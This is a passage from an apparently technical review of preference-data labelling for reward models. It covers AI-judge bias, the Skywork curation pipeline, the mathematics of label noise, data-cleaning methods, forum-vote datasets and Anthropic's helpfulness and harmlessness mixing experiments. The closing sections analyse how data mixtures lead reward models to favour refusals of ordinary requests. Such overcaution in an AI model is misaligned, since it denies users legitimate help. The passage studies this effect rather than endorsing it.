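In a test closer to preference data, the team first trained a model on answers written by people. It then sampled two responses to each prompt, had GPT-4o or Gemini choose between them, and trained the model on those choices with DPO. The model was therefore trained on the judge's labels but not on its writing. The leakage score was 5.2%, equivalent to win rates of about 53% and 47%. Training on a judge's labels evidently passes on some of its preferences, but much less than training on its answers does.

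This evidence is indirect, since the team trained no reward model. It suggests that the risk is greatest in datasets where the judge or a closely related model also generated some of the responses. The labels would then favour that model's responses, which a reward model can identify from provenance cues. Public datasets often have this problem because the same few leading models generate and judge the responses.

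Asking a judge to be fair is unlikely to help, because judges did no better than guessing when Li and colleagues asked them to identify their students' responses. The responses did contain detectable differences, since a small trained classifier identified which of three students had written a response 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the responses to neutralize their style cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT-4o and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. The bias was weakest on mathematics and stronger on questions without a single right answer.

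The team also compared remedies on pairs that people had labelled, in which one response came from a student of GPT-4. With GPT-4 as the judge, errors in favour of its students exceeded errors against them by 17.8 percentage points. The gap was 18.3 points with a changed prompt and 15.6 when the judge reasoned step by step. Adjusting the verdicts with a separate calibration set reduced it most, to 7.3. A builder who knows which models wrote the responses can more simply choose a judge from a family that wrote none of them.

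### Deciding which pairs need a person

If people and AI judges make different errors, a builder can send each pair to whichever is more likely to label it well. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), Miranda and colleagues start with pairs that have both a human label and an AI label, and train reward models on many mixtures of the two. They then fit a model that predicts a reward model's quality from the kinds of pairs that people labelled. For new pairs, a router searches for the way of dividing the labelling between people and the judge that has the best predicted result.

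Miranda and colleagues report that mixtures chosen in this way produced better reward models than either human or AI labels alone. This implies that the judge labelled some pairs better than people did, since replacing human labels with worse ones would not have improved the reward model. The router may also miss whatever is not measured by the test it learned to predict.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, choose pairs by how wrong the AI label is likely to be. Let $p$ be the labelling model's estimate of the probability that a particular person prefers the first response, and let $\mu$ be the average estimate of three other models. If $\mu$ is right, the expected squared error of $p$ is

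$$\mu(1-p)^2 + (1-\mu)p^2.$$

If the labelling model's estimate is 0.9 and the other models average 0.3, the expected error is 0.57. It falls to 0.25 if both are 0.5, and to 0.09 if both are 0.9. The method therefore first collects human labels for pairs where the labelling model is confident and the others disagree, ahead of pairs where every model is unsure. It can also give more weight to people whose preferences the AI labels represent poorly, or to a group the developer considers especially important.

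With both priorities applied, the team used true labels for 20% of the pairs and AI labels for the rest. In predicting preferences, the resulting DPO policies closed 75% to 86% of the gap between policies trained only on AI labels and those trained only on true labels. By comparison, true labels for a random 20% of the pairs would remove about 20% of the label error.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The "people" were simulated characters with synthetic preferences, so their labels contained none of the disagreement found among real annotators. The characters also had different preferences, whereas an ordinary reward model learns one standard for everyone. The team did not train an explicit reward model.

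Other builders now make the AI judge the default. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) includes a prompt for a router that decides whether a person or an AI should answer each question. Under this prompt, the router chooses the AI unless the question matches one of a few patterns. The stated reason is that the AI beats untrained raters on most of the benchmark, which is a premise of the prompt and not an experimental result.

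### The two stages of the Skywork pipeline

Liu and colleagues use AI judges for most pairs too, but they show the judges examples that people have labelled. The first of their pipeline's two stages ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs from public datasets. People labelled the "gold" pairs, which the team used to test reward models and guide the judges. The judges labelled the "silver" pairs, which the team used for training.

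1. Language models describe each pair. They give the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what a user would want, and a guideline for judging this particular pair.
2. Annotators label the gold pairs with the help of these descriptions. They must use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code. They may consult other AI systems, but the final decision has to be their own. They discard pairs that they cannot decide.
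3. The team trains a reward model on the silver pairs and tests it on the gold pairs.
4. A search finds unverified pairs similar to those that gave the reward model trouble. If the reward model gave the correct label a probability $p$ of 0.5 or less, the search returns eight similar pairs. Otherwise it returns $8(1-p)$, rounded up, which is four pairs at $p = 0.6$ and one at $p = 0.9$.
5. AI judges label the new pairs. Each prompt includes up to eight similar gold pairs with their human labels. Several models vote several times each, with the responses in random order, and the pipeline combines the votes.

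The next round starts with the enlarged gold and silver sets, so labelling effort keeps moving to the kinds of pairs that the current reward model handles badly.

The second stage applies the results to tens of millions of further pairs without any human work. The team trains another reward model on the gold pairs alone. A public pair keeps its original label if this gold reward model agrees with it and so does either the best reward model from the first stage or the AI judges. The two stages together kept 26 million of the 40 million pairs. People who checked a sample of the pairs that passed the second stage's filter agreed with 86% of the labels, compared with 71% when the team filtered with two of its older reward models instead.

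The human labeling effort was small by industry standards. Fewer than 20 annotators worked over about nine months and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. The total was roughly 100,000 labels for an estimated $8,000 to $80,000, although some of the annotators were authors who worked without pay. In a budgeting example, the team assumes $0.50 for a human label and $0.05 for an AI label that draws on human examples.

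### What the human labels added

The team tested parts of the pipeline by training explicit reward models, so this evidence is direct. They tested only the first round because repeating the whole process would have taken too long. Filtering new pairs with human labels raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while filtering them with AI judges alone raised it by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Showing the AI judges similar human-labelled pairs raised the score by 0.9 points compared with AI labels made without such examples.

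The judges may have done poorly partly because they weren't much better than the reward model they were supposed to improve. GPT-4o, one of the judges in the early rounds, averaged 71.4 on the six benchmarks other than RewardBench 2. The starting reward model in the next experiment scored 71.0.

That experiment varied the help that annotators received. The same people labelled three similar sets of pairs, one under each condition.

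| What the annotators had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting point) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| The same, plus the AI-written descriptions | 72.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and AI tools | 74.2 |

The 0.4-point gain from unaided people is within the 0.6-point noise between similar sets of pairs and close to the 0.1-point gain from AI judges alone. The 3.2-point gain came only when people had AI-written guidelines, search engines and AI assistants. Most of what the team calls human curation is this combination of people and AI systems.

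A third experiment followed the process through all eight rounds of the first stage. The judge-only version kept every pair whose label agreed with the current reward model and had AI judges decide the rest, without human examples. The team also tried adding back discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

| Data after eight rounds | Average score | With reversed pairs added |
|---|---|---|
| No curation | 72.2 | |
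| Judge-only filtering | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Human-guided curation | 79.0 | 83.0 |

The main comparison, 83.0 against 74.5, includes the reversed pairs. Excluding them reduces the gap from 8.5 points to 4.8, which is still far more than the noise between runs.

The judge-only version still had some human influence, because it used the same collected pairs and reward model checkpoints as the main pipeline, and human labels had helped to select both. This should have improved its results, so a fully automatic pipeline might have done even worse. However, the version accepted any label that matched its reward model's prediction, without sending the pair to AI judges. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from wrong labels that matched the reward model's own errors, and a design that sent every pair to the judges might have done better.

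### What the agreement rates measure

Liu and colleagues also relabelled the gold pairs in four ways and measured how often the new labels matched the original ones.

| How the pairs were relabelled | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| AI judges with human curation and similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

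They conclude that human-guided AI labelling beats both people and AI judges working alone. The figures fit that conclusion, but they measure agreement with the gold labels, which isn't the same as accuracy. The people who made the gold labels had used AI tools. To save time, the team also had language models check the responses in many objective pairs, so annotators saw a verdict of correct or incorrect before they decided. People relabelling without such tools were bound to match these labels less often. The table doesn't show how often a second group of people with the same tools would have matched the gold labels, which is the natural upper limit for any method.

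The best method also had the advantage of seeing similar gold pairs. A judge learns from these how to assess a response, but it also learns the conventions of this team, which had fewer than 20 annotators and included some of the paper's authors. On subjective pairs, it is hard to tell good assessment from team convention. Annotators had to follow the guideline for each pair instead of their own taste, and the team acknowledges that this may leave out minority preferences.

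Votes from people with no connection to the team suggest that the labels reflect more than its own conventions. The 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model trained on the 26 million pairs matched 77.3% of Chatbot Arena visitors' votes in PPE, while GPT-4o matched 67.7% and the best earlier open reward model in the comparison matched 64.2%. This result reflects the whole pipeline, including the amount of data, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the human labels.

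The judges have also improved since the first-round experiments. In the early stages, the team used models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, and by the final stage it had added stronger ones, several with web search. The combined votes of all the judges, tested directly on the seven benchmarks, averaged 86.0, about the same as the Llama reward model's 85.7.

The combined judges scored 6 points higher than that reward model on PPE's correctness test and 8 points higher on JudgeBench, where the questions have known answers. They scored about 2 points lower on user votes and about 4 points lower on RMB and RM-Bench. The agreement table shows a similar pattern, with AI judges alone trailing unaided people by 6 points on objective pairs and 13 on subjective ones. With judges of this strength, human labels are probably most valuable for questions of taste, while good tools matter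 more than human labelers for questions of fact.

The finding that judge-only filtering adds almost nothing therefore applies only to the first-round judges. Liu and colleagues write that they could not afford to run fully automatic labelling at scale with the latest reasoning models. To update the comparison, someone would have to repeat the first-round experiment with current judges, give them the search and code tools that the annotators had, and test the resulting reward models against labels from people outside the project.

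## Small clean datasets against large noisy ones

A dataset builder with a fixed budget can collect more preference pairs or check the ones already collected. The better choice depends on whether the label errors are random. Extra pairs can make up for random errors at a price that is easy to calculate. But if the errors follow a pattern, extra pairs from the same source reinforce the same mistakes in the reward model.

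### What random errors cost

Suppose careful people would prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability $p$, and a random fraction $e$ of the labels point the wrong way. Response 1 then appears in the dataset as the chosen response with probability

$$(1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p.$$

If labels are flipped at random with probability $e$, the lead over even odds of a response that would win a fraction $p$ of clean comparisons shrinks from $p - \tfrac12$ to $(1-2e)(p - \tfrac12)$. With 20% errors, a response that would win 73% of clean comparisons wins 64%. The same response remains preferred at any error rate below one half.

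Each noisy pair carries less evidence, though. In a sample of $n$ close comparisons, chance moves the win rate by about $1/(2\sqrt n)$. If label noise shrinks a lead to $1-2e$ times its original size, detecting it equally reliably takes $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs.

| Random errors | Pairs needed, compared with clean labels | Value of 100,000 such pairs, in clean pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 64,000 |
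| 20% | 2.8 times | 36,000 |
| 30% | 6.25 times | 16,000 |
| 40% | 25 times | 4,000 |

Random errors also shrink the gaps between scores. With 20% of labels wrong, even a much better response can win at most 80% of its comparisons in the data, so the largest score gap the labels can justify is $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. This doesn't hurt best-of-N sampling, which depends only on the order of the scores.

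A noisy batch can even reduce the value of a clean one, because the standard loss gives every pair the same weight. Write $s = 1-2e$ for the strength of the signal. Then $n_1$ pairs of strength $s_1$ and $n_2$ pairs of strength $s_2$ are together worth

$$\frac{(n_1 s_1 + n_2 s_2)^2}{n_1+n_2}$$

clean pairs. Adding a small batch raises this number only if $s_2$ is more than half of $s_1$. If the existing labels are perfect, extra labels with over 25% errors make the dataset worse. If 20% of the existing labels are wrong, the limit is 35%. (This assumes that the new pairs test the same preferences as the old ones. Pairs that cover new kinds of prompts may be worth adding at a higher error rate.)

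### Errors that follow a pattern

Now suppose the worse answer is the longer one in a third of the pairs. A labeller wrongly picks it in 60% of those pairs and makes no other mistakes. The overall error rate is 20% again, but the better answer wins only 40% of the time in those pairs. After 100 such comparisons, the standard error is about 5 points, so the evidence for the wrong rule, scoring the longer answer higher, is still modest. After 10,000, the standard error is half a point, and the reward model is trained on strong evidence for that rule.

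Cheap labels can therefore be worse value than their price suggests. At the prices in the budgeting example for the second Skywork series, a dollar buys 20 AI labels or two human ones. AI judges working alone disagreed with the reference labels on 25% of objective pairs. If these disagreements were random errors, the 20 AI labels would be worth five clean ones. Yet filtering by AI judges alone improved the reward model much less than human-guided filtering did. Systematic errors by the judges would explain this, although the two procedures also differed in other ways.

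### Reversing labels on purpose

Shen and colleagues tested the random case directly by reversing a randomly chosen share of the labels in four public datasets and training explicit reward models on the altered data. The table shows how much of its accuracy on held-out pairs each reward model kept with 30% of the training labels reversed.

| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena | PKU-SafeRLHF |
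|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

They conclude that reward model performance hardly changes until 30% to 40% of the labels are wrong. Reporting the percentage of accuracy a model keeps understates the effect of noise, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If a reward model that is 70% accurate keeps 90% of its accuracy, it falls to 63% and loses about a third of its lead over guessing. If it keeps 78.9%, as in the table, it falls to 55% and loses three quarters of that lead.

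As the formula implies, reversing more labels moved the reward models' predicted probabilities towards 0.5. In most cases they did not cross it, so the rankings stayed correct while confidence fell. This made the probabilities better calibrated. For a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, reversing 30% of the labels reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on RewardBench from 0.183 to 0.086.

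Confidence fell fastest for HH-RLHF and the Arena data, and Shen and colleagues suspect that HH-RLHF already contained more errors. That is plausible because signal strengths (1 minus twice the error rate) multiply. If 20% of the labels are already wrong and an experimenter reverses a random 30%, the remaining strength is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, or 38% errors. But the Arena models kept their accuracy well, so confidence and accuracy suggest different noise levels for that dataset.

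The experiment also allows a rough check of the formula, by which reversing 30% of the labels should do as much damage as discarding 84% of the pairs. Training on only 10% to 25% of the pairs in HH-RLHF was enough to reach 95% of the accuracy achieved with the full dataset, so the reversals should have lowered accuracy by around 5%. They lowered it by 7% to 21%. One possible reason is that a large network can memorize wrong labels instead of averaging them out, which would make the formula a lower bound on the damage.

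Datasets like these tolerate noise because they contain more pairs than the reward model needs. For the 7-billion-parameter models, doubling the number of pairs improved accuracy on held-out data only slightly. On RewardBench, larger samples often didn't improve scores and sometimes lowered them. UltraFeedback was the best dataset for chat at every sample size, HH-RLHF for reasoning and PKU-SafeRLHF for safety, so choosing a suitable dataset mattered more than using all of it. These results don't show how systematic errors affect reward models, because Shen and colleagues reversed randomly chosen labels.

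### How Skywork cut 378,000 pairs to 80,000

The best-known case for small datasets is Skywork's first preference collection. Liu and colleagues started with 378,000 pairs from seven public datasets, with 93% of the pairs coming from the four Magpie datasets. They reduced the Magpie share in three steps.

1. Score each pair by the average of the ArmoRM scores of its two responses.
2. Subtract 0.1 from the scores of pairs written by Llama 3 8B and 0.05 from those written by Llama 3 70B. ArmoRM had often rated the 8B model's responses above those of the larger models, which the team took for a bias.
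3. Keep the top 30% of the mathematics pairs, the top 30% of the coding pairs and the top 10% of everything else.

This left 59,539 Magpie pairs, half of them about mathematics. The team added 7,221 pairs from HelpSteer2, all 8,504 from OffsetBias and a selection of safety pairs, for a total of about 82,000.

Most of this procedure doesn't check whether labels are correct, although Liu and colleagues present the result as evidence that quality matters more than quantity. A pair with a wrong label could still rank high if ArmoRM scored both responses highly. The selection mainly changed the data mixture, making mathematics much more prominent and raising the share of OffsetBias, whose rejected responses are attractive but flawed, from about 2% to 10%.

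They then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reward models on the selected pairs, on all 378,000 pairs, and on the separate Preference 700K mixture.

| Training pairs | RewardBench average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000 | 86.9 | 98.0 | 67.3 | 89.4 | 93.0 |
| 378,000 | 91.8 | 94.6 | 84.5 | 91.5 | 96.5 |
| 80,000 | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 |

The smallest dataset also gives the highest score when the base model is Gemma 2 27B (88.1 with Preference 700K, 92.6 with the full replacement collection and 93.8 with the reduced version). Most of the improvement comes from replacing Preference 700K with a different collection. Cutting that collection by almost four fifths added only 0.7 points for the 8B model and 1.2 for the 27B model. It also greatly reduced the amount of training, since models were trained for two epochs on either version and the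 full one is more than four times the size.

Most of the gain over Preference 700K comes from Chat Hard, where the wrong answer tends to be fluent but off-target. OffsetBias trains a reward model on such answers, so its data may account for much of the improvement, though it supplies only about 2% of the 378,000 pairs.

The team later filtered the 80,000 pairs further by hand and with several language models. The 8B model scored 94.9 when trained on the remaining 66,000 pairs. It scored 95.5 when the team added 20,000 pairs chosen from the discarded Magpie data. Liu and colleagues held these models back for more testing because they could not tell whether the scores reflected a better reward signal or overfitting to RewardBench.

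### The same comparison on seven benchmarks

Liu and colleagues' later results on seven benchmarks justify that caution. The results cover two versions of the 80,000-pair dataset, from before and after the team removed pairs whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench.

| Training pairs | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Average of the other five scores | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000 | 85.6 | 64.0 | 66.2 | 68.7 |
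| 80,000, original | 92.5 | 73.1 | 65.1 | 70.1 |
| 80,000, after removal | 93.1 | 71.8 | 63.8 | 69.1 |

The small dataset still leads by 0.4 to 1.4 points on average, but only because of the two versions of RewardBench. On the other five scores, the larger dataset leads by 1.1 to 2.4 points.

The comparison isn't fully controlled. Both 80,000-pair models use Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the score for the 700,000 pairs comes from the forty-dataset comparison, whose base model is unnamed. The base model or training settings may not match, since Preference 700K scores 85.6 on RewardBench here but scored 86.9 in the earlier experiment. Another reward model trained on Preference 700K, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, averages 67.5 over the seven scores, but it uses the older Llama 3. A difference in base models could easily account for a point or two.

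Part of the original claim is still useful. A reward model trained on 80,000 selected pairs performed about as well overall as one trained on nearly nine times as many, and far better on the kind of test that the selection suited. The comparison doesn't show that the discarded pairs were harmful.

### Growth with and without curation

Liu and colleagues' second collection provides a stronger test because they evaluated the same pool of pairs as it grew, using an early version with 16 million pairs. The first stage of their pipeline combines human labels with AI judges. After each of eight rounds in this stage, they trained explicit reward models on three versions of the data: all pairs with their original labels, only the pairs that passed the filter, and the filtered pairs plus the rejected ones with their labels reversed. They averaged the scores over the benchmarks other than RewardBench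 2.

| Round | Original labels | Filtered | Filtered, plus reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting data | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| 2 | 71.5 | 74.5 | 77.5 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| 6 | 72.0 | 77.0 | 82.2 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

The original labels improved the reward model slightly over the eight rounds. The second stage added 12 million more pairs. When these pairs kept their original labels, the reward model was no better than the one trained on the starting data alone, but curating them produced the largest gains.

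In one training run, an 8-billion-parameter reward model needed only the first 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the mixture, to overtake the previous best open reward model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B. That model has almost nine times as many parameters and was trained on data from Skywork's first collection. The 290,000 pairs were not cheap to produce, however, because they came from a pool that had already passed through the pipeline, and the reward models that filtered the pool had been trained on many more human labels than a project of that size would normally buy.

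Reversed pairs led to an improvement, even though most builders would throw them away. Liu and colleagues had people check the filter on both reversed and kept pairs, with several reward models.

| Reward models used as the filter | People agreed with the kept labels | People agreed with the reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two models from the first Skywork series | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from the first stage | 78% | 79% |
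| Model trained only on human-verified pairs | 84% | 88% |
| The last two together | 86% | 92% |

With the full filter, a reversed pair was more likely to match human judgment than a pair that kept its label. (If the people who did the checking followed the same guidelines as the team's annotators, these rates would be somewhat too high.)

These rates help explain the growth curves. If the last row held for all 26 million kept pairs and all 14 million discarded ones, 41% of the original labels would contradict human judgment. By the formula for random errors, all 40 million pairs would then be only as useful as 1.2 million clean ones. The 26 million kept pairs would equal 13.5 million clean ones, and adding the other 14 million with reversed labels would raise this to about 23 million. The real errors surely aren't random, and human checkers disagree with one another, so these figures only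 illustrate how a filter can make a dataset more useful while removing a third of it.

For the final 8-billion-parameter model, adding reversed pairs raised the seven-benchmark average from 85.8 to 88.6. The team lacked the money to verify the reversed pairs further, and it warns that they may contain noise or preferences that the benchmarks don't cover. It adds that some of the discarded pairs were probably fine, since language models and reward models made most of the decisions.

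### Removing suspect pairs or reversing them

Most builders cannot reproduce this pipeline and have to use simpler methods. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 methods for cleaning preference data. Most of them look for labels that seem wrong, in one of four ways:

- An AI judge, GPT-4o, scores both responses. The label is suspect if the rejected response gets the higher score.
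- Eight reward models, trained on the dataset itself with different random seeds, score each pair. The suspect pairs are those with the smallest average lead for the chosen response, including those where it trails.
- Six public reward models vote. In one version a label is suspect if more than half of them prefer the rejected response, and in the other only if all six do.
- A language model measures how much easier each response is to predict once the prompt is known. Suspect pairs are those with the smallest difference between the chosen and rejected responses on this measure.

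The builder then removes the suspect pairs or reverses their labels. The remaining methods filter the data without checking whether the preference labels are correct. Two of them tag each prompt by topic and keep 6,000 prompts. One selects prompts that have many tags, and the other selects prompts that together cover many different tags. Another method removes pairs whose chosen response is too easy to predict from the prompt, or is no easier to predict with the prompt than without it.

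If a dataset's labels consistently favour longer answers, the eight reward models trained on it learn to favour them too, and correctly labelled exceptions look mislabelled. Outside judges and public reward models avoid this circularity but have their own biases.

Yeh and Li trained Llama 3 8B on each cleaned dataset, first by imitating the chosen responses and then with DPO. The results are indirect evidence about reward models, and cleaning also changed which responses the policy learned to imitate. The table shows the average score a separate reward model gave the policies' responses. Where there are two numbers, the first is for removing suspect pairs and the second for reversing them.

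| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| AI judge | 6.11 / 5.77 | 4.19 / 3.99 | 6.93 / 5.75 | 5.66 / 5.30 |
| Dataset's own reward models | 6.33 / 5.25 | 3.89 / 4.11 | 6.48 / 6.13 | 6.53 / 5.21 |
| Six reward models, unanimous | 6.28 / 6.84 | 4.05 / 4.02 | 3.27 / 3.20 | 5.21 / 5.37 |
| Six reward models, majority | 7.29 / 7.01 | 4.25 / 4.03 | 8.48 / 3.18 | 6.83 / 5.46 |
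| 6,000 prompts with many tags | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| 6,000 prompts with varied tags | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

Removing the pairs that a majority of the six reward models rejected gave the best result on all four datasets. Removing pairs beat reversing their labels in 16 of 20 comparisons across the methods that offer both options. The two tag-based methods did better than no cleaning on every dataset except UltraFeedback, although they check no labels and keep only 6,000 prompts.

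The individual numbers may be unreliable. Any pair flagged by a unanimous vote is also flagged by a majority vote. Yet on PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the unanimously flagged pairs cut the average score almost in half, while removing all the majority-flagged pairs raised it by a third. Something other than label quality, such as unstable training, probably affected these runs. The scores also came from a reward model, which may favour cleaning done by other reward models.

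Differences in filter accuracy can explain both the advantage of removal and Skywork's success with reversed labels. By the rule for mixing batches, reversed pairs help only if their signal is more than about half as strong as that of the kept pairs. With Skywork's full filter, 86% of the kept labels match human judgment, so reversed labels need to match about 68% of the time, and they match 92% of the time. With the two older reward models, 71% of the kept labels match, so reversed labels need to match about 60.5% of the time. They match only 60% of the time, so reversing them would add almost nothing.

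Yeh and Li's six voters were leading public reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, so their votes may have been about as unreliable as those of the older Skywork models. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own pipeline. When AI judges filtered the data without human examples, adding reversed pairs lowered the score at seven of the nine points they measured. Builders should therefore have people check a sample of the suspect pairs before reversing any.

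### Fifteen million forum votes

The best evidence for large noisy datasets comes from *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which used votes from public forums instead of labels from annotators. For each question, it drew two answers at random and marked the one with more net votes as preferred. These labels are noisy because votes also depend on things like when someone posted an answer and how many people saw it.

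Even this project began with a choice about quality. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums.

| Benchmark | StackExchange | Quora | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 69.0 | 77.0 |
| RMB | 76.7 | 66.1 | 59.5 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 60.9 | 60.7 |
| PPE, user votes | 62.8 | 60.2 | 55.1 |
| PPE, correctness | 62.1 | 57.7 | 59.4 |

With equal numbers of pairs, StackExchange data was ahead on every test, by up to 17 points. Pairs from its mathematics board alone did almost as well, even on tests of general preferences. The team therefore scaled up only the StackExchange data, to about 15 million pairs, and trained explicit reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters.

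More pairs helped with some kinds of judgment but not others. On tests with subtly flawed or off-topic answers, the loss fell steadily for all three models. On six tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and precise instructions, the smallest model improved on none, the middle one improved slightly on two and got worse on others, and the largest improved on all six. On three tests of subjective preference, the loss soon stopped falling or began to rise for all three models.

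A rising loss doesn't necessarily mean worse rankings. If a reward model ranks 70% of pairs correctly, with a score difference of 1 in every pair, its average loss is 0.61. Doubling every difference makes the model more confident and raises the loss to 0.73 without changing any ranking. But overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because the team also rescaled the score differences to fit each test and still found no improvement with more pairs.

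Wang and colleagues suspect that learning to rely less on style can conflict with scoring well on subjective tests. Early in training, the reward model ranked 82% of held-out pairs correctly when the preferred answer was longer, but only 57% when it was shorter. With more training pairs, accuracy kept rising when the preferred answer was shorter and stayed about the same when it was longer. The model had begun with a crude preference for length, which the minority of pairs with shorter preferred answers gradually corrected. If the people or AI judges behind a subjective test also favour longer answers, a reward model that loses this preference will score worse on the test.

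Best-of-N results support this explanation. When the 72-billion-parameter model chose among 256 responses, its results on AlpacaEval peaked after 600,000 training pairs, but its results on Arena-Hard, another chat test, kept improving until about 10 million. Arena-Hard's judge is told to value conciseness, while AlpacaEval's is only asked which answer people would like best.

At first, the model's predictions depended on length more than the voters' choices did. Adding more pairs narrowed that gap, but it could not have removed the voters' own preference for longer answers, because that preference is systematic in the labels.

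Model size may also explain why 15 million unfiltered votes were useful while 12 million uncurated Skywork pairs were not. The reward models in the second Skywork series have at most 8 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the forum votes also made little progress on objective questions. The forum votes also came from one site with fairly consistent standards, whereas the Skywork pool combined more than 40 sources with different labellers. Liu and colleagues do not report testing a much larger model on the uncurated pool, so such a model might still benefit from it.

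A developer can use a large noisy dataset and a small clean one at different stages of training. Wang and colleagues took the reward model trained on forum votes and trained it further on three ordinary preference datasets. The table compares the resulting 72-billion-parameter models with ones that started from the plain language model.

| Second training set | Mathematics (PPE) | Code (RM-Bench) | User votes (PPE) |
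|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 69.9 → 77.2 | 60.8 → 69.3 | 64.8 → 66.7 |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 72.8 → 78.2 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 65.1 → 66.9 |
| RLHFlow mixture, 800,000 pairs | 79.4 → 83.0 | 72.2 → 73.5 | 68.1 → 68.9 |

The forum votes helped most when the second dataset was small. Training on the votes first improved results on 17 of 18 reward model tests when the second dataset was HelpSteer2's 7,000 pairs, labelled by trained annotators, but on only 11 when it was the 800,000-pair mixture. On the three tests in the table, the model trained on forum votes and then on HelpSteer2 came within three points of the one trained on the 800,000-pair mixture alone.

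## The balance of harmlessness and helpfulness comparisons

Correctly labelled comparisons can teach a reward model to score refusals higher or lower. A refusal is the better response to a request for help stealing a car, but the worse response to a question about how to replace a car battery. Developers often collect the two kinds of comparison separately, with *harmlessness* comparisons on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour and *helpfulness* comparisons on ordinary requests. The balance between them affects how the reward model scores refusals, including refusals of requests that neither dataset contains.

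### A reward model that recognizes only refusals

Suppose that in every pair one response refuses and the other complies, and that the reward model can detect nothing else. Labellers prefer the refusal on harmful prompts and the compliant response on ordinary ones. If a share $q$ of the prompts are harmful, training gives refusals a lead of

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

At $q = 0.6$ the lead is 0.41, so the reward model scores refusal higher on every prompt, which is correct for all the harmful prompts and wrong for all the ordinary ones. At $q = 0.4$ the lead is −0.41, and the model is right on all the ordinary prompts and wrong on all the harmful ones. Adjusting the mixture can't fix this model, since moving from 49% to 51% harmful prompts reverses every ranking.

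A better reward model has to use the prompt, but a score that depends only on the prompt cancels out of the loss. The model needs a feature that combines the prompt with the response, such as "refuses a harmful request". Let $a$ be a refusal's reward minus the other response's reward on ordinary prompts, and let $a+b$ be that difference on harmful ones. Ordinary pairs push $a$ below zero and harmful pairs push $a+b$ above zero, so a model trained on both can fit every label.

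A dataset with only harmful prompts does not determine $a$ separately from $b$. If both start at zero, gradient descent raises them equally, so refusal's lead on ordinary prompts is half its lead on harmful ones. The model then prefers refusal on both kinds of prompts, even though it could have learned to distinguish them.

Real models also misclassify some prompts. Suppose a model classifies 20% of harmful prompts as ordinary and 20% of ordinary prompts as harmful. When it classifies a prompt as harmful, refusal is more likely to be the preferred response if more than 20% of the training prompts are harmful. When it classifies a prompt as ordinary, refusal is more likely to be preferred only if more than 80% are harmful. Between 20% and 80%, the response the model scores higher therefore depends on how it classifies the prompt. Below 20% it scores compliance higher for every prompt, and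 above 80% it scores refusal higher for every prompt.

| Prompts the model misreads | Share of harmful prompts at which it still uses the prompt | Accuracy on both kinds within that range |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% to 95% | 95% |
| 20% | 20% to 80% | 80% |
| 40% | 40% to 60% | 60% |

The shares in the table cover only pairs that compare a refusal with a compliant response, and they can differ greatly from the proportions of the whole dataset. For example, a dataset might contain 5,000 harmlessness pairs in which the refusal wins and 95,000 ordinary pairs, of which only 500 contain a refusal that loses. Safety data makes up 5% of this dataset, but refusal wins 91% of its comparisons with compliance. A model that misreads 20% of prompts would learn to prefer refusal everywhere.

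### Anthropic's mixing experiments

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes Anthropic's classic experiments on this balance. The models are old, but the experiments are direct evidence because the team trained explicit reward models (which it calls preference models) and varied the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons while holding the total number fixed.

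For the helpfulness data, paid workers asked a language model for help with any text-based task and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful responses, a practice called *red teaming*, and picked the *more harmful* of the two, so training treats the other response as the better one. Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and its researchers later agreed with only about 63% of their labels. Much of this data became the public dataset HH-RLHF.

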